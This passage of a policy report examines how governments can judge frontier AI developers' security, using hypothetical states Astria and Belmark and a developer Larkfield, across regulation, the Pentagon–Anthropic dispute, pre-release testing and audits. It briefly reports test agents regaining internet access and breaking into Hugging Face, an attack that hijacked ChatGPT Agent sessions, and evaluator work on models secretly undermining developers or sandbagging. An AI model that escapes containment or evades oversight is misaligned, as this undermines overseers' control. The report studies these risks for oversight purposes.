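| Option | Who would run it | Security | Compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | The agency that runs FedRAMP | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
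| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Low | Low | Light |

Under mandatory standards, officials would inspect developers in person, try to break into their systems and, in serious cases, suspend their operations. Mitch and colleagues think this option is the most likely to produce defences that can stop attacks by a state. They also expect it to cost companies the most, and warn that strict rules could shut out small firms or help foreign competitors that face none.

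Authorisation would cover only developers that want federal business, and if the requirements were too strict, some would decide not to seek it. An industry consortium would understand how developers work but would be tempted to set an easy standard to attract members. Under the fourth option, the government could share intelligence with companies, test their defences and help vet their staff, without requiring anything of them.

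The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and no country has tried all four options on AI developers. The researchers think the choice depends on how dangerous frontier AI might become, with government-led regimes for those who expect catastrophe and lighter ones for those who don't. The options would also give Belmark very different amounts of evidence. Mandatory inspection would give the strongest evidence, though Astria might keep the results secret. An industry consortium would publish a list of certified companies, while self-regulation might leave Belmark with only Larkfield's own claims.

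### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has gone furthest towards the first option, at least on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including an American developer that has never sought a European government contract. Developers of the most capable models must provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and following the EU code is one way to show that they do.

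Suppose the Commission wants to know who can copy Larkfield's weights. It may start with an informal discussion. It can then send a request under Article 91 of the Act, stating the purpose, the information it wants, the deadline and the possible fines. Larkfield has to answer. If it refuses, or intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

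If the answer is not enough to judge whether Larkfield complies, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through the model's usual interface or by other technical means. Under Article 93 it can then require Larkfield to comply with its obligations or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model or take it off the market.

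The Commission's powers cover more of the company than a facility clearance does, but may allow a less thorough inspection. The articles on general-purpose models give the Commission no express right to enter a data centre, interview engineers or test security by trying to steal the weights. An inspector who relies on written answers can catch a contradiction, but may not notice a control that staff ignore. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

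A company's written answer to the European Commission would still be better evidence than a blog post, because a false statement to the Commission could cost the company a lot of money. Governments outside the EU may never see the answer, since officials must protect trade secrets.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, a company it had cleared. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude Gov since March 2025 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits were already in place when the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) granted Anthropic its Top Secret clearance. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its terms with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

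On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

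The formal designations followed on 3 March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
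| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two judges to one, 25 September |
| In force in late November | No | Yes |

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model could contain hidden biases or "backdoors", and that the company had grown hostile in the press. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later explained that he meant an offer to let officials call the company and ask for an exception to one of its limits.

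A more modest argument for the Pentagon, which does not depend on sabotage, is that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made this complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Commanders need to know what their software will do. A developer's training shapes what its model refuses, and testing might not reveal every refusal beforehand.

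Anthropic answered that it can't see, change or switch off a model the Pentagon is running, and that its two limits are contract terms that it can't enforce by technical means. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its public views and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

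The San Francisco court agreed with Anthropic on nearly everything. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, though it accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked. By then the government had retreated from its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The judge doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Agencies later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model.

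The Washington court applied a broader law and asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. Its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The San Francisco court had described what appears to be the same episode, in which the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the Washington judges thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

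Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and saw no connection with its public advocacy. The majority found that the Pentagon had skipped legally required procedures, but that this had not changed the outcome. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

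On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, given its record in three earlier ones. The two sides had announced no settlement by then, and the government's opposition is the latest known step in court.

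The surviving designation lets the Pentagon order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from defence contracts. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling could let the government use a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic companies over their terms of service.

### What a foreign government learns from the label

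Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that US officials more often call a company a supply chain risk because they suspect ties to an adversary government. The court cases give a foreign ministry that uses Claude little reason to suspect a backdoor, though the usual reason for the label might lead it to. The Washington judges did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive, and neither ruling depended on how well the company protects its weights.

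When the appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, it decided only that Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, not that Anthropic was a risk. It also resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour because national security was involved. In an interview on 20 November, however, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes, Michael said that an appeals court had confirmed that Anthropic was a risk, and then gave the company's terms of service as the reason.

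The foreign ministry learns that Anthropic kept refusing two uses despite heavy pressure from Washington. Some foreign customers may find that reassuring, given RAND's warning that weights are hard to protect from the state where a developer operates. But the Commerce Department's June letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and a ministry that depended on either would have lost it without warning.

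Because Anthropic sued, other governments can also see how the Pentagon reached its decision, which is unusual for a security assessment. Michael's memorandum is dated 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. The Pentagon did not explain in its file which milder measures it considered, although the law allows a designation only if no milder measure is reasonably available. DCSA, by contrast, had examined the company for 18 months before clearing it.

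If Astria put a similar label on Larkfield, Belmark could ask what kind of risk the label referred to, who had assessed that risk, and whether they had done so before or after the decision. It should ask the same questions about a favourable label. A government that excludes one company for rejecting its contract terms might also be lenient when vetting another that accepts them, and Belmark would hear only that the second company had passed.

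## Government testing before release and the choice of trusted partners

A government has to test a company's next model before release to learn what it will be able to do, because clearances and contract disputes reveal little about its abilities. Officials in the United States and Britain have obtained this early access mainly through voluntary agreements with developers.

### How a test works

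CAISI, a centre within NIST, is the main civilian tester in the United States. Early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By May 2026 CAISI also had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations.

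If Larkfield had such an agreement with Astria, a test might go like this:

1. Access: Larkfield opens accounts on its own servers for Astria's testers, who can use the model but can't copy its weights. If the tests draw on secret information, Astria may want the model on a classified system of its own, and then it has a copy to guard.
2. Versions: Larkfield supplies the version it plans to sell and another with its safeguards reduced or removed. The ordinary version might refuse to write attack software, so testing it alone would show how well the model refuses but not how well it can attack.
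3. Tests: specialists from several agencies set the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and also try to get round the safeguards on the ordinary version.
4. Feedback: the testers tell Larkfield what they found. Larkfield can then repair the safeguards, delay the release or go ahead anyway.

Feedback from government testing can be useful to a developer. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the model could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

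The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, works in much the same way and has no power to stop a release. It puts a lot of effort into attacking safeguards. OpenAI gave it versions of its models without safeguards and details of how its internal monitors worked. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of ways to get help with biological weapons despite the protections.

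The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre, now called CAISSI, has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months. Two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

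### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a separate process for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

Government testing starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's capabilities. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Keeping the tests secret prevents adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result. Hickok (2026) adds in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a developer's staff might not learn the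 result if they lack security clearances.

The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting White House advisers and CISA, the cyber-defence agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards, because they have secure facilities and take no money from developers. However, these centres depend on government contracts, which would make them less independent of the Pentagon than of developers such as OpenAI.

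The rest of the process is voluntary, and the developer has to start it by asking whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order sets no length for the period between release to partners and public release. It also doesn't specify what happens if the testers find something alarming.

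The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The partners' early access is meant to "promote secure innovation" and help protect critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies.

Section 3 of the order ends with a clause that prevents the section from being used as authority for any mandatory licence or approval before release. The clause does not limit the government's other powers. The Commerce Department relied on export law in its June letter to Anthropic, sent ten days after Trump signed the order.

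### What is known about its use

The White House said it completed the framework by its August deadline and was discussing next steps with industry, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. They reportedly won the freedom to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference. The framework reportedly does not cover models with published weights.

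In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but he did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. There is no known public list of covered models or trusted partners.

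The best evidence of how officials choose partners comes from June, before they had finished the framework. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly but began with a small group at the administration's request. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number at about 20. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cyber model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

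| Model and date | Who got it first | The government's known part in choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations, rising to about 200 in June | None known. Anthropic ran the programme |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | About 20 partners | It reportedly approved them |
| Anthropic's strongest cyber model, 26 June | A limited group | It approved the limited release |
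| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Some cybersecurity customers | Unknown |

Accounts of the GPT-5.6 release differ on how much control the government had. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI proposed names and officials could object, but neither shows whether officials rejected anyone.

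Only Astra came out after the framework was complete. OpenAI gave it first to some cybersecurity customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. It is unclear who chose those customers or whether the NSA had designated Astra a covered model.

### What a test says about the company

A test before release can show that a model is able to do something dangerous. If Larkfield's model breaks into Astria's simulated network in 7 of 20 attempts, it clearly has that ability. Twenty failures would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because attackers might have more time or better tools and instructions. The result also depends on what the testers examine. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, pointed out that an agent can reach the right answer after making a serious mistake, which testers will miss unless they read every step.

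Astria can't learn from any of this whether Larkfield can keep the model secure, because testers who work through an account have no reason to check how many engineers can copy the weights. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a separate memorandum telling defence and intelligence agencies to help companies secure their data centres. But the executive order doesn't make a developer's security a condition for releasing a covered model.

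The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 Sol for broad release. By that day, the agents that later broke into Hugging Face had regained internet access during an OpenAI test that included Sol. The government may have been right about the version it cleared, since OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. But the clearance was not evidence that OpenAI had its test systems under control.

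A government's tests carry a similar risk. Officials who run a powerful model without safeguards must isolate it at least as well as a developer does. The order requires cybersecurity and insider-risk protection for models in government hands, but the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. Larkfield might reasonably ask for evidence of Astria's security before handing anything over.

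### Vetting companies that only handle a model

A trusted partner normally gets an account rather than the model's weights, so it needs different vetting from a developer. The main danger is that someone uses the partner's account to find flaws in other people's software. A useful check would cover which employees and contractors can log in, whether the partner records what they do, and how quickly it would report a breach. In April, a contractor's access helped an unauthorised group get into Mythos. By June, Anthropic had expanded the programme to about four times as many organisations, each of which could make a similar mistake.

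The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It requires security protections when the government receives a model, but mentions none for partners. The unpublished framework may fill these gaps. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that companies badly want partner status, but that people outside the administration were confused about the programme.

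The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might receive covered models. They are sensible choices if the aim is to protect those who most need help, but many have few security staff and would struggle to keep an account secure. The order also creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, which could help small organisations without giving them access to the model.

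The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what a partner does. Published criteria would let a rejected company see what it lacked and make favouritism easier to spot. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use partner selection against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. There is no public evidence that officials have done this to a partner, but because the criteria are secret, there might be none even if they had.

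It is also unclear whether a foreign company can become a trusted partner. Section 3 has no nationality rule, so its wording would allow this. But if the Commerce Department repeated the licence demand it made of Anthropic in June, being a trusted partner might not exempt a foreign bank from that demand.

Foreign governments have had early access before. The British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. Conner notes that outsiders do not know whether the new framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access as moving quietly out of open politics. If Belmark wants to test Larkfield's model itself, it should ask both Larkfield and Astria and get Astria's agreement in writing, since Larkfield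 may not be free to keep its promise.

### Voluntary or mandatory testing

The administration considered an early draft of the order, never signed, that would have made the process mandatory. Trump postponed a planned signing on 21 May because he did not want to impede the American lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. Speed is the simplest argument for a voluntary process. Agencies can also start without waiting for Congress and change their tests as models improve.

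The need for cooperation may be a better argument for voluntary testing. Testers depend on developers for versions of their systems without safeguards and for engineers who can explain how those systems work. A company that volunteers may help more than one doing the minimum the law requires. Mandatory testing would also need far more staff than CAISSI has, or a shortage of testers would delay every release. And a law requiring approval before release would probably face a First Amendment challenge on free speech grounds, although it might survive.

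The obvious weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can refuse it. The Congressional Research Service adds that narrow criteria or too short a review could let dangerous models through. It notes that bills in Congress would require testing of some models before release. The White House has not ruled out legislation. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the accord on safety practices that six AI companies signed there in September says it "may make sense" to put its steps into law later.

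The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the process is already compulsory in practice. It thinks OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 partly because it had just seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic to withdraw two models. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with published reasons and a right to challenge the restriction in court. OpenAI's delay lasted only about 12 days, and the company described it as cooperation, so this case doesn't prove coercion. But a company that sells to the government and fears export controls isn't entirely free to refuse.

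The voluntary process is less attractive to developers than it sounds. They may face pressure similar to that of a licensing system, but without written rules or a way to appeal. Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August to explain which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could challenge a decision. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions could push foreign governments and businesses towards Chinese models.

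Mandatory testing would give a foreign government better evidence, provided that the list of models covered by the law was public. Belmark would then know that Larkfield's model had been tested, even if it never saw the score. Under a voluntary process, Astria's silence about the model could mean that Larkfield refused to take part, that the model fell below the threshold, or that the testers found something they prefer not to discuss.

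## Independent audits of AI companies

An independent audit can reveal facts about Larkfield that a test of its model does not, such as how many engineers can copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed plan for such audits in January 2026. They want private auditors, including non-profits, to check developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would also compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

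They argue that outsiders can't judge a developer from what it publishes, because many important details have to stay confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also doubt that governments alone have enough skilled people. Some of the co-authors have an interest in the plan, since they work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models.

### Four levels of assurance

The plan's four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, while RAND's security levels describe the strength of a company's defences. An auditor could therefore find, at a high assurance level, that a company's security is very poor.

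| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, if large investments began soon |
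| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, on the same condition |

The costs are rough guesses. The last two dates look optimistic, since the same paper calls AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

At AAL-1, auditors study one system. They have account access to several versions of the model, can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, and read a few internal documents. The company gives them an organisation chart and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditors also run their own tests for dangerous abilities and interview key staff. They might find that the model can write working attack software, or that a policy plainly contradicts the company's other documents. They rely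 on the company's word for most other things, so they would miss an undisclosed model, a rule that staff ignore, or deliberate concealment.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see samples of training logs, records of how the company uses its computing power, and reports of past incidents, and they interview staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's tests to check that it ran them as described, look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and confirm that they are examining the model customers use. This should expose sloppy work, cherry-picked results and failures of basic security. But the auditors assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

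At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system, process or decision, and have full access to every model. Several accredited firms stay for years and review training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. They also compare the work done by the company's chips with the work the company has declared ("compute accounting"). A large difference could point to a hidden training run. AAL-3 should reveal most concealment, but it could fail if somebody has tampered with the monitoring tools or the hardware.

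AAL-4 is for a reader, as a rival government might be, who expects the company to cheat whenever it can. Separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The teams should be able to find even fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model without its safeguards. A completely new method of evasion could still defeat them.

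### How an accurate audit can mislead

An auditor can assess one product correctly and still give readers a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe several ways it happens.

A developer has many models, including unreleased research models, customer-specific versions, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors who approve the public product may learn nothing about the others, just as the government's clearance of GPT-5.6 Sol provided no evidence about OpenAI's internal tests.

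A product can also change after the audit. The company may give the same model a new tool or loosen a filter, which makes it easier to misuse. Parts of a product that work well alone may fail in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request might still help a user who splits the request into innocent-looking pieces and sends them from several accounts.

The error most relevant to theft is judging a company's security by its public service. Larkfield could require strong passwords, limit each customer's use and watch for abuse, yet store its model weights on poorly guarded research servers. A thief could copy the weights from those servers without getting past the service's protections.

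Under the plan, auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor settings that can change at any time. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if any of them changed.

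The auditors should also list in their report what they left out and why, including any access the company refused them. Belmark might learn more from that list than from the report's conclusion.

### One claim audited at two levels

Suppose Larkfield claims that no unauthorised person can copy its model weights.

An AAL-1 audit lasts three weeks. Questioning the model does not help the auditors check this claim, so they have to rely on Larkfield's access policy, a description of its storage and an interview with its head of security. They would notice if these contradicted one another. If there were no contradictions, they could honestly report that they had found no evidence of unauthorised access without having seen the list of accounts.

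AAL-3 auditors would take the list directly from the storage system and compare it with the managers' approvals. Suppose they find 312 accounts that can copy the weights. The 300 approved engineers have one each, nine belong to people who have left the company, and the test team's automated programs use three. Nobody approved those 12 accounts, so the claim is false, even though the paperwork looked consistent.

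The auditors would then search for other copies of the weights, such as backups, unfinished versions and any in a customer's data centre. A team of professional hackers, starting with an ordinary employee's credentials, would try to steal a copy. Monitoring software would report each new account. Compute accounting might reveal an undeclared copy running on Larkfield's machines, but it would not detect a stolen copy running on a thief's machines.

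If Larkfield closed the 12 accounts, the auditors could report a year later that, as far as their monitoring showed, only approved people had been able to copy the weights during that year. That would be much stronger evidence than the AAL-1 report, but it still wouldn't fully support Larkfield's original claim. An intelligence service might be able to steal the weights even if a team of hired hackers had failed.

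The claim also has a loophole, because Larkfield decides who counts as authorised. Larkfield has approved all 300 engineers, but RAND's SL3 would let at most 20 people make copies. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that Larkfield meets a standard too weak to stop a spy, so Belmark should ask which standard the auditors used as well as which assurance level they reached.

### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses

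AI assessors currently rely on a mix of donations and payments from developers. As a basic safeguard, their pay must not depend on what they find. Even then, an auditor may soften a criticism, hoping the company will hire it again. An unpaid assessor faces similar pressure if it needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model.

Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk, or a regulator could pay from a fund or an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues don't pick one of these alternatives because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

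The small number of frontier developers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's judgement. An auditor whose only clients were four developers paying equal fees would get 25 per cent of its fees from each. A large accounting firm could stay under the limit because it has other clients, but it would have to keep its audits separate from any consulting it sells to the same developer.

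Individuals also have conflicts of interest, because many people who understand frontier AI own shares in a developer. Under the plan, a lead auditor could not hold a direct stake in the company being audited. Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would also have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper does not specify its length. A long one could leave too few qualified people, since probably only a few hundred worked full-time on assessing frontier AI. As a compromise, someone who recently worked for a developer could do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor.

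*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded a lot of AI safety work. These ties give an evaluator no obvious reason to favour a developer, but a government that distrusts the movement may still ignore the evaluator's findings.

Auditors also need oversight. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit, so it could pay more than a government agency, but the government would approve its standards. It could accredit auditors, have a second firm repeat an audit to see whether the results match, and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work.

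The most useful part of this idea for Belmark is that several governments could appoint and remove the body's board members, so Astria would not control it alone. For now, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors formed in December 2025, has a voluntary standard that covers matters such as disclosing conflicts of interest. All the Forum's founding members are in the United States or Britain.

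The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private auditing industry. A government assessor wouldn't depend on developers' fees. But it might have other reasons to be unfair, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. The American testing centre's budget would also pay for only a few continuous audits.

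### Internal auditors

A company can also employ its own auditors, who answer to the board of directors and not to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of work for them: checking a model's abilities and safeguards, checking the systems around it, and checking how the company makes and enforces decisions.

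Protection of weights belongs to the second kind. Gomez and colleagues think it is easier to audit than the model itself, because ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills and the controls change more slowly. Tests of a model go out of date quickly as people find new ways around its safeguards. Major releases come roughly 110 days apart, according to the paper, so a developer that audited its models once a year could release three between audits.

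Internal auditors can have wider and more continuous access than most outsiders, and their employer has less reason to fear a leak. But they are less independent, because the company pays their salaries. A mixed team, with an internal head of audit and outside specialists, would keep the most sensitive material among employees while including people with less to lose by criticising the company. Giving the whole audit to an outside firm would look more independent but would expose more secrets.

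Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to reassure outsiders by itself. It could still help an outside auditor, who could read the internal team's past reports and check whether Larkfield had fixed the problems they described. If the team had never reported anything serious, the outside auditor might question how thoroughly it had looked.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

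Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic has given six METR researchers company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. The researchers cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

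METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified.

Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Middle-tier evaluators get less access but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Lowest-tier evaluators, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Belmark should therefore find out which tier an "independent review" of Anthropic came from, because Anthropic could have approved a favourable report from the lowest tier and withheld approval from unfavourable ones.

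ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements OpenAI has signed with four evaluators. Depending on the task, the evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and talk to the engineers responsible.

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
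- METR will do two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies after training.
- Goodfire will study models during training to find faults. It will publish what it learns, though its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

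METR has much deeper access at Anthropic than an AAL-1 audit provides, and its work there shares some features of AAL-3, such as the ability to follow events as they happen. But AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors and the authority to examine everything, and METR can't see how Anthropic's models are built, so the arrangement seems closer to AAL-2.

For a government worried about theft, the larger problem is that the evaluators' work does not focus on security. OpenAI's four evaluators are studying how its models behave and whether the company would notice if one misbehaved. None has the announced task of finding out whether a spy could copy the weights. METR is free to write about Anthropic's practices, but its team has the access that alignment researchers have, and a security audit would need different experts.

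METR now works inside two competing companies. That could help it compare them, but Brundage and colleagues note that when developers share an auditor, one may worry that its secrets will reach the other. A mistake in METR's methods could also mislead the public about both companies.

### Audits in law

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that existing laws generally required developers to have safety and security policies but set few standards for what the policies should achieve, which leaves auditors little to check against. Companies that sign the stricter EU code must undergo independent external evaluation, at least if they can find qualified assessors. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

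American state legislators have also taken up audits, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with AB 1405 and SB 813. An early version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report misconduct by auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have let private bodies chosen by the state's attorney general certify developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits.

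Offering legal protection in return for an audit would give developers a strong reason to seek one, but it could also lead them to look for the easiest one. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off. They suggest that governments could start by requiring audits of the AI they buy for sensitive uses such as health and defence. This requirement would not cover developers that don't sell to governments.

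### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord, which commits each company to four layers of checks.

1. Controls: the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also has to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
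2. Internal team: employees check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
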